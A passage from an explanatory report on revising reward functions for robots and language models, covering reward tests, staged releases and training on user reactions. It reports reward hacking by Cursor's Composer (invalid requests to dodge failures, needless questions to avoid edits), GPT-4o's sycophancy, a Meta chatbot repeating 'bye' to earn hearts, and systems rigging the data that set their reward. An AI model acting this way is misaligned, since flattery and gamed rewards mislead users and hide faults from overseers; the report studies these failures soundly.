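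The method groups similar situations and asks more questions in groups where recent answers contradicted the robot's predictions. It chooses a format for each question based on how much the robot has learned from that format so far, how likely the person is to respond, and how much effort the response takes, with a bonus for formats it has rarely tried. A classifier extends the answers to situations the robot hasn't asked about, and the robot adds the resulting penalty to its task reward.

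In four simulated tasks, the method caused about as much harm as the best alternative, or less, when allowed the same number of questions. To avoid harm, the robot took longer routes. In a task where it could break vases, its average path cost was 63.0, compared with 36.0 for a robot that ignored side effects and 54.5 for one that knew the true penalties, so some of its extra caution was unnecessary. In a city navigation task, where driving on grass did damage, its path cost of 49.2 was close to the fully informed robot's 51.4.

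Before it has any feedback, this robot assumes that all its actions are harmless, which is the opposite of worst-case planning. It can therefore start work immediately, but it does damage in situations it has not yet asked about. The simulated people always answered accurately and at once. Asking only for corrections worked well but requires constant supervision, and the best order of feedback formats varied by task.

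### Handing control to a person

A robot that meets an unforeseen situation during a delivery can also call an operator for help. If interrupting the operator carries a 2-point penalty, calling is barely worthwhile for the averaging planner at the first wet patch, where an answer is worth 2.3 points, and no longer worthwhile after one recorded detour. Calling whenever the robot is uncertain would tire the operators, and their help is not always useful.

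In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used simulated missions to train a system to decide when to ask a person for help. The system earned reward for exploring new ground and for alerts that led to progress. It also learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would add. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking photographs of objects it had found.

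| | No alerts | Alerts when the robot stalled | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored in 10 minutes | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Fewer, better-timed alerts improved the result and reduced the supervisors' workload, which partly addresses the concern about constant interruptions. But the robot in these experiments knew its goal and only needed help reaching it. A robot can cross a wet floor without stalling, so a system trained to notice poor progress would not call anyone. The hospital robot would have to call for help when it was uncertain about the reward, which these experiments did not test. *INSIGHT* (2025) describes another approach, training a monitor for a robot arm on steps and whole attempts that people have labelled as ones where the robot should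 have asked for help.

Help also takes time to arrive. With the learned alerts, Spot took an average of 11 seconds to get going again after an alert. At full speed, the hospital robot would travel about 16 metres in that time, so it has to stop before it calls for help, and it may block the corridor while it waits. A car at 30 metres per second would travel 330 metres and cannot simply stop in its lane, so it needs a safe manoeuvre that it can complete without help.

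## How can one tell that the reward is at fault, and test a revised one?

When an operator takes over from a robot, the cause may be a flawed reward function or training that failed to maximise it. If the reward is sound, revising it is likely to make things worse. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2022) gives a test that needs only a recording of a person doing better than the system.

### Scoring the person and the system

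Engineers use the current reward to score the person's trajectory and the system's. If the person's trajectory scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly, but the algorithm that searches for a high total (the optimiser) failed to find the better one. If the system's trajectory scores at least as high, the reward is wrong. In Ng's example, a helicopter lands with its engine off, but more roughly than a human pilot would. The pilot only has to land better than the helicopter's own controller.

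The hospital's original reward gives 24 points to the operator's slow crossing of the wet patch and 30 to the robot's fast one, so the reward is at fault. Suppose the engineers add the penalty of 5 points per second for driving fast on wet floors and retrain the robot, but it still crosses fast. Its trajectory now scores 20 against the operator's 24, so the optimiser is at fault, and the engineers should fix the training before changing the penalty again.

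Ng recommends repeating the comparison over many errors and counting how many are due to the reward. If 95% are, even a perfect optimiser would remove only about 5% of the errors.

The test can mislead engineers when the fault is in perception. If the robot's sensor reads the wet floor as dry, the fast crossing still scores 30 in the log under the repaired formula, and the engineers will conclude that the formula is wrong. Marking the water by hand and scoring the trajectories again gives 20 against 24, which reveals the sensor fault. The comparison is also valid only if the person did better than the robot. In the Q-OIL experiments, people's corrections were often no better than the robot's own actions. A takeover also cuts the robot's trajectory short, so engineers have to simulate the rest before they can score it.

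Even when a result suggests that the optimiser is at fault, the reward may also be wrong. The repaired formula still gives 30 points for circling an empty storeroom for 20 seconds, which is more than either crossing earns, so a better optimiser might find that trajectory.

Some comparisons need no recordings. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares a drive that ends in a crash halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. It reports that, of nine published driving rewards that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crash higher.

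Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, and the reward ranks the same pairs by their totals. Without ties, the coefficient is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

so 17 agreements and 3 disagreements give 0.7. It requires no true reward, only someone's preferences.

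In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. All of them could see how their weights scored each trajectory in a pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, and one of the researchers supplied the preferences. Even with the coefficient, people adjusted the weights an average of 44 times.

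### What a new reward does to learning in progress

Off-policy algorithms reuse past steps and their scores, which are stored in a replay buffer. Revising the reward makes those scores wrong. If the delivery robot makes a decision every half second, the buffer records 0.75 points for each step of fast driving on a wet floor. Under the repaired reward, the same step is worth −1.75. If the buffer mixes old and new scores, the robot trains on conflicting scores for identical steps.

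Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem with on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience and therefore need much more of it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) keeps the old experience and rescores it. At regular intervals, a teacher compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour. The algorithm refits the reward network to all the comparisons so far, rescores every step in the buffer with it, and then resumes training the policy and the value estimates. In a simulated four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons, rescoring clearly improved the result. The teacher was a program that knew the true reward, but the benefit of consistent scores should not depend on who made the comparisons. *PRIMT* (2025) still uses this procedure.

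Rescoring works only if the records contain what the new reward measures. If the hospital's robot saved its speed and position but no images or moisture readings, nobody can tell which old steps deserve the penalty. The engineers then have to discard the doubtful records or collect new ones.

Value estimates also become outdated, because they sum future rewards under the old scores. With an algorithm that updates each value from the next step's value, the first pass over the rescored buffer changes the value of driving fast on the wet floor. The second pass can change the value of the step before it, and only the fifth reaches decisions made two seconds before the water. If the engineers test the policy too soon, the new penalty may seem to have had no effect.

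Retraining can damage earlier skills too. Updates for wet floors change the same network that steers through doorways, and if the new training data contain few doorways, nothing corrects the damage. One remedy is to keep plenty of ordinary, rescored trips in the buffer, which is similar to Abels and colleagues' training on past weights.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Engineers could compare two rewards by training a policy on each, but this is slow and can mislead. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good reward looks bad if training fails. This test can also miss errors in a reward. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The trained agent still goes to A, and the error appears only when A is out of reach.

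Subtracting one reward's scores from the other's does not work either, because doubling every score or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers without changing the best policy. Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, removes such differences first. It replaces the score for moving from state s to s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

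where S, A and S′ are randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping has lowered every score for leaving s by 5, the term −R(s, A, S′) adds the 5 back. The term for s′ does the same for arrivals, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted scores over a sample of transitions:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, 0.98 gives 0.1, and −1 gives 1.

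The result depends on the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward except near a false goal, where it gives more reward than at the real goal. The table compares Mirage with two learned rewards. The last column gives the true reward that policies earned after training on each; policies trained on the true reward earned −5.19.

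| Reward | Distance from the truth, random movement | Distance, expert movement | Distance, mixture of both | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from scores | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked better than both learned rewards when the sample contained only one of the two kinds of movement, because the sampled movements rarely or never reached the false goal. Similarly, if a sample contains no wet floors, the distance between the hospital's original and repaired rewards is zero.

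Gleave and colleagues proved that the distance between two reward functions limits how much reward the best policy for one can lose under the other. The limit is 16K / (1 − γ) times the distance times the size of the reward, where K grows if the trained policies often make transitions that are rare in the sample. With γ = 0.99, K = 10 and a distance of 0.01, the limit is 160 times the size of the reward. A policy that earned a reward of that size at every step would have a discounted total of only 100 times that size, so the guarantee is weak unless the distance is tiny and the sample covers the policies' transitions well.

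*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. In a given environment, the worst loss from using one reward in place of the other, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance. EPIC does not guarantee such bounds. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for one STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

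The proofs require a finite number of states, and estimates from samples can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.90 when it should have been 0. The estimated distance to the reversed reward was 1.71, so the ranking was still useful.

The hospital cannot use a distance between two rewards to decide which is better, because nobody has the true reward to compare them with. In revision, the distance is most useful for checking that a repair changed only what the engineers intended. They can calculate it separately for dry corridors, where it should be close to zero.

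### Estimating a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how much reward a new policy would earn from records of a different policy. The simplest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded trips that the new policy would be more likely to make. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the estimate from one trip as

total reward × product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the recorded action / old policy's probability of it)

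Suppose the old policy slowed down at a wet patch in 20 of 100 recorded trips, and the new one would do so 90% of the time. Each slow trip gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each fast one gets 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Under the repaired reward, a slow trip earns 24 points and a fast one earns 20, so the estimate is (20 × 4.5 × 24 + 80 × 0.125 × 20) / 100 = 23.6 points, exactly what the new policy would average.

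The method quickly becomes less reliable as trips get longer. If a trip has five wet patches, the new policy would slow down at all of them 59% of the time, but the old policy would do so on only one trip in 3,125. Such a trip would have a weight of about 1,845, so the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the records include one. If the old policy never slowed down, weighting cannot make up for the missing data.

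Fitted-Q evaluation avoids the long product. It trains a value function so that each recorded action's value equals its reward plus γ times the value of whatever the new policy would do next. The estimate for a state can then use data from every trip that passes through it. The records must still cover the states and actions that the new policy uses, and the value function must be flexible enough to fit the policy's values. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests checking a simple value function's errors on held-out steps, since errors that grow from stage to stage are a sign that the function is too simple.

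When the logs cover too few actions, collecting better logs helps more than improving the estimation formula. Jiang and Xie note that some commercial systems add a little random choice so that their logs cover more actions. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) describe the trade-off. Favouring high-reward actions makes estimates less variable but risks missing actions that a new policy may take. A hospital could safely randomise a robot's speed between slow and normal on dry floors, but could not safely randomise whether it avoids people.

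Off-policy evaluation also takes the reward as given. Under the hospital's original reward, the old policy averages 28.8 points at the single wet patch and the new one averages 24.6, so someone relying on an accurate evaluation would reject the repair.

### Choosing a reward by off-policy evaluation

Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation*, nevertheless use off-policy evaluation to choose both the measurements a system receives and its reward. For the measurements, they train a policy on each candidate set and pick the set whose policy has the highest estimated value. For the reward, they take one policy known to be good and one known to be bad, estimate the value of each under every candidate reward, and look for the reward that gives the largest difference between the two estimates.

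On Lunar Lander, the estimates ranked the sets of measurements correctly, although the estimates hardly differed and were far from the real scores. The original set had the highest estimate (8,954.86) and scored 230.86 points in the simulator. Adding two random measurements lowered the estimate to 8,950.66 and the score to 93.96, and removing the lander's position lowered them to 8,947.54 and −15.47.

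The reward test on Lunar Lander provides almost no evidence. For all four candidate rewards, the average values of the good and bad policies differed by less than 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. Standardising each policy's results separately would produce this, since it sets every average to zero. Singh and colleagues chose the full reward because it scored highest on a second measure of separation, but that score was also close to zero (0.0000356, against 0.0000275 for the runner-up).

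They then used records of nine people working on MATB-II, a NASA simulation in which one person tracks a target, monitors gauges, manages fuel and answers radio calls while software can take over a task. The first candidate reward penalised bad performance, the second rewarded good performance, and the third did both. The gaps between a trained policy and a random one were 2.10, 2.17 and 2.14. The second reward should have won under the paper's stated rule, but the researchers chose the third because it did best on two other measures of separation. Distinguishing a trained policy from a random one is an easy test, and all three rewards passed it easily.

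Nineteen new people then worked with a rule-based assistant and one of two learned assistants. The second learned assistant kept training during the session. Lower numbers are better.

| Task | Rule-based | Learned | Learned, still training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error (pixels) | 26.18 | 24.10 | 24.73 |
| Monitoring failures | 19.45% | 15.56% | 26.57% |
| Fuel management failures | 5.41% | 10.23% | 11.09% |
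| Radio failures | 24.40% | 25.54% | 18.05% |

No assistant was best at everything. Further training was associated with fewer radio failures but more monitoring failures, which suggests that updating a policy during use can make some failures more common. The experiment did not include assistants trained on the two rejected rewards, so it does not show that the selection method picked the right reward.

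### Releasing a revised reward

Testing should begin with a replay of past failures. Engineers restart a simulation a few seconds before each recorded takeover and let the revised policy drive. They also check that the revised reward scores the person's trajectory above the robot's old one. These tests show whether the revision fixes the original problem and, like Baidu's offline tuning, keep half-tested rewards away from the public. The replay should also include uneventful trips, because a robot that moves slowly everywhere would pass every wet-floor test.

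A revised reward can fit the takeovers used to revise it and still fail on others, so engineers need to hold some back for testing. They should hold back all the takeovers from certain corridors, operators or days, because choosing individual moments at random would put nearly identical records of the same takeover in both the revision and test data. If the revised reward ranks the held-out pairs correctly, the repair probably applies beyond the cases used to make it.

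Held-out takeovers cannot reveal faults in situations that only the retrained policy reaches. Releasing that policy in stages can reveal them while few people are exposed. The new policy might first propose actions without carrying them out, then drive one corridor under supervision, then make a tenth of all deliveries. Randomly assigning deliveries to the old and new policies exposes both to similar conditions, so a quiet week does not favor the new one.

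Each stage has to last long enough for the engineers to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose operators take over on 2% of trips with the old policy and 4% with the new one. In 100 trips with each, the engineers would expect two takeovers and four, but chance often produces a difference that small. In 1,000 trips with each, they would expect 20, give or take about 4, and 40, give or take about 6. They should also count slips, complaints and late deliveries, because problems that the revised reward omits will not show up in its score.

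Rollback limits the damage when a fault gets through. The hospital should decide in advance what will trigger it, such as one injury or a doubling of takeovers, so that nobody argues about it during an incident. It should also save the reward, policy, value estimates and scored buffer as one version. If the engineers restored only the old reward, the robot would keep following the new policy until retraining changed it.

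## What happens when users' reactions to a language model feed its reward?

People often react to a language model's output by pressing thumbs-up, copying an answer, undoing an edit or writing back to complain, though most users do not react at all. Companies can turn these reactions into rewards and retrain the model on them, much as the hospital could revise its robot's reward after a takeover. But an operator who takes over has usually been watching the robot and knows what it is supposed to do. A chatbot user judges one answer, often with no way of checking it, and may react to how pleasant it is to read.

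Users' reactions are appealing because they provide so much data. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and each time a user accepts or ignores a suggestion, Cursor gets a data point without paying for it.

### From reactions to rewards

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

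0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The engineers chose that threshold, and users' reactions taught the model which suggestions clear it. The reward Cursor really uses also takes account of a suggestion's size. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both changes are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had to ignore fewer bad ones.

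A user who doesn't react to a language model's answer may still have liked it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copied answer as one that the user both liked and bothered to copy. Suppose users like 70% of factual answers and copy half of the ones they like, while they like 90% of replies in casual conversation but copy only 5% of those. The copy rates are then 35% and 4.5%, so a system that counts every uncopied answer as a failure will learn to favour factual answers, even though users like them less often.

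Users' reactions can also set only one term of a reward. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that looks for bugs in code. Its main reward compares the model's reports with known bugs. To decide how much to penalise slowness, the team recorded how long colleagues waited before they switched to something else. The penalty for a given delay is based on the share of people who would have left by then. When the team trained for accuracy and speed together, the model tended to produce fast, shallow analyses that missed real bugs, so they trained for accuracy first and added the penalty in a short second phase.

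### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for a programmer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Each cycle takes about five hours.

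Cursor needs this speed because its training is on-policy, which requires fresh data from the model being trained. Older data makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different users different versions of Composer. Edits by the new version stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The faster responses may account for some of the drop in complaints. The first two measures are close to what the training rewards, so they are a poor way to detect code that people keep and later regret.

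Training on live reactions also produced two cases of reward hacking. In the first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file-reading command that the software could not parse. Composer learned to make these requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Training makes genuine attempts at a hard task less probable if they usually fail, but nothing lowered the probability of invalid requests, so their share grew. Cursor now keeps the invalid requests and counts them as failures.

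The second case came from the reward itself, which depended partly on the edits Composer made. Composer was not penalised for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Tab's reward creates the same incentive, because doing nothing earns 0 and a probable failure earns less. This behaviour is intended for Tab, since a missing suggestion barely inconveniences the programmer. But needless questions waste the time of someone who has asked an agent to do a job. A flat penalty on questions would also be wrong, since some requests are ambiguous. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward function to stop the decline.

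This fault can also arise with simulated users. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent trained partly with simulated users who left out information, so it had to ask for more in some tasks. The agent then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The developers added one penalty for needless content, including follow-up questions, and another for withholding an answer, for instance by asking for clarification instead. They set the strength of each penalty based on how often its detector agreed with human labels.

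### Is every hack a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues concede that training on live reactions gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

The argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and a reward that fully did so could not be hacked. In both of Cursor's cases, the hack worked because it kept a failure out of the reward. When Composer made an invalid request, there was no example to learn from, and when it asked a question instead of editing, there was no edit for the user to reject. Cursor found the second hack by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which someone had to think to measure separately from the reward. Jackson and colleagues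 do not explain how they found the first.

A hack is therefore likely to be reported if it annoys users in a way the company records, or changes something the company monitors. If Composer writes code that works but has a security hole, users who keep the code reward it anyway. Cursor usually receives its feedback within an hour of an edit, but the hole might go unnoticed for a month. At one release every five hours, Cursor could have released 144 newer versions by then. Longer tasks may help a little. Jackson and colleagues expect agents that work alone for hours to get fewer but clearer reactions, because users will be judging a finished result.

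Hacks that users enjoy are the hardest to detect this way, because the reports that come in are favourable.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

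OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory, which carries information between conversations, and to the use of fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

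This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the ratings signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The main signal scores the honest answer higher by the same amount in every row, but once that signal's weight drops below about 0.57, training favours flattery. Several small changes could together push the weight below that point even if none of them would alone.

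OpenAI's tests before the release did not reveal the problem. None of them measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable figures more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

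By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The thumbs signal is only a probable cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so that message may also have contributed.

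OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw no easy fix and thought a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

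### Why the two faults came to light differently

| | Composer's needless questions | GPT-4o's sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| User data in the reward | Responses to the agent's work, including its edits | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |
| Measurement that could show the fault | How often the agent edited code | None in the release tests |
| Who was well placed to notice | Engineers with records of many sessions | People who read the answers closely |
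| When the company recognised it | During continuous training; no interval published | Two days after the full release |
| Response | A changed reward function | New instructions, then the previous version |

A programmer who gets one unnecessary question has little reason to suspect a trend, but the trend is obvious in a chart of editing rates. By contrast, a careful reader may recognise sycophancy in a single conversation, even though it can look like success in a chart of ratings. With more users, OpenAI's A/B test would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have shown that the approval was undeserved.

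A better test would measure the fault directly. For example, a tester could ask the model to judge the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. People can only design such a test for a fault they have thought of, so a tester's vague unease is worth investigating even when it conflicts with the numbers. Investigating it matters more with a five-hour cycle, which leaves people little time to try each version at length.

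### What Meta measured

OpenAI published no figures on the effect of the thumbs signal, but Meta has published a controlled trial of a similar signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. Because only about 0.1% of messages receive one, they raised the share with hearts to 10% in the training data to give the model enough examples of them. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week, though this is only a correlation.

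They then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on trained annotators' judgements, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | No hearts | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
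| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increase in hearts was real but small in absolute terms. At a base rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase means 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%, so its gain could be very small. The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

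The goodbyes were a case of reward hacking. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas Composer had learned to ask too many, because the two companies counted different reactions.

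Across ten earlier chatbots, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, and it still predicted the direction of change after training. But hearts were a flawed signal, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such cases with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward instead.

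A later Meta project gave user reactions a smaller role. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, even after heavy filtering. They based the main reward on trained annotators' preferences instead, and used predictions of two reactions, a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation, only to help select training examples.

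The team tested eight versions after the public launch. Seven increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% for how regularly people used the product and 19.4% for how much they used it. Version 12 left the first measure almost unchanged (+0.05%) and lowered the second by 2.9%. Before its release, the reward models had rated it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, compared with the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. Its use of emojis had also risen sharply. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two win rates, as a sign that training has gone too far.

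Meta's results also support Cursor's emphasis on fresh data. Training on prompts from the latest model's conversations increased the amount of use by 10.6% more than training on prompts from earlier versions. Reward models also went out of date. One trained on data up to November 2024 agreed with annotators on 54.6% of comparisons from live chats in the next batch, barely better than chance. A version retrained with that batch reached 66.9%.

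However, all these gains are in engagement, which was the team's stated aim. People may talk to a chatbot longer because it is good company or because they find it hard to stop, and an A/B test of usage cannot show which.

### Learning from what users write back

A written complaint contains more information than a thumbs-down, because it often describes what was wrong. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of user messages, users tried again with some feedback on the previous answer, while in only 1.25% they expressed praise or satisfaction.

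Researchers had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. Another model compared its answers with ChatGPT's original answers. The trained model won 52.0% of these comparisons, up from 32.5% before training. In a study of ten people, participants also preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

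But the users' words accounted for only part of this improvement. A version trained on rewrites by a model that saw neither the complaint nor the original answer won 46.3%, achieving about 70% of the improvement. The researchers also used an existing reward model to discard bad rewrites, and without this filtering the method gained only 2.5 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from judgements the researchers had before they looked at any user's reaction.

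In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got mixed results from a similar approach. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that WildChat users had complained about, and trained a smaller model, Vicuna-7B, on the rewrites.

| Training | Short questions | Longer, more complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Rewrites made without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
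| Rewrites made with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint helped on short questions, but on complex ones it left the model worse than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because complaints teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which gets in the way when instructions are already clear. They also found that praise can be a bad guide. In one of their two collections of conversations, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, and users were encouraging the model to continue.

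It is also possible to learn from a follow-up without rewriting the answer or fitting a reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, run the same model a second time with the user's next message in view, and check how the probability of each token in its original answer changes:

score for a token = log(probability with the follow-up in view / probability without it)

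Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model replies with a full sentence, and the user complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the first unnecessary word from 60% to 6%, that word gets a score of log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely next time. An unrelated follow-up hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns little from it.

Training on 14,000 conversations selected for containing feedback raised one model's score from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of general answers and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. With randomly chosen conversations, the scores were 50.7 and 84.5, and performance on hard mathematics and coding questions fell slightly. The gains were modest but required no labels. In simulations, the method also adapted to individual users, and when a simulated user reversed its preferences after 250 exchanges, the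 model soon adjusted.

That adaptability is also a risk because the method does not distinguish a reasonable correction from pressure to break a rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could use repeated exchanges to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

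## Can a system influence the data that revise its reward?

A system's behaviour affects which corrections people make, how they rate it and sometimes what they want. If it learns its reward from these reactions while trying to maximise that reward, it may get more reward by influencing what it learns than by doing the job well. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when this can happen.

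### A child with two parents

In the main example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. A future banker can earn 10 points and a future doctor only 1, so the child would rather hear "banker". Whether the child can get that answer by choosing which parent to ask depends on what each parent would say.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
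|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree, on either career with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker", the father says "doctor", and the child knows it | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

When the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that the child cannot change. When the child knows that they disagree, choosing which parent to ask means choosing a career. When each parent decides by coin toss, the child cannot improve the odds of getting a particular career, but the choice of parent still decides the career whenever the two tosses differ.

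To put this in symbols, let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after that history. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule P(R | μ), which depends only on the environment μ, satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), with the sum over every possible environment μ

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the system is in. No such rule exists in the coin-toss case, because in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the rule would have to give the banker reward a probability of 1 to fit the mother's answer and 0 to fit the father's.

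Unriggability is a weaker condition. Let E(h) be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) × E(h), with the sum over every history h

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the history onwards. Every uninfluenceable process meets this condition.

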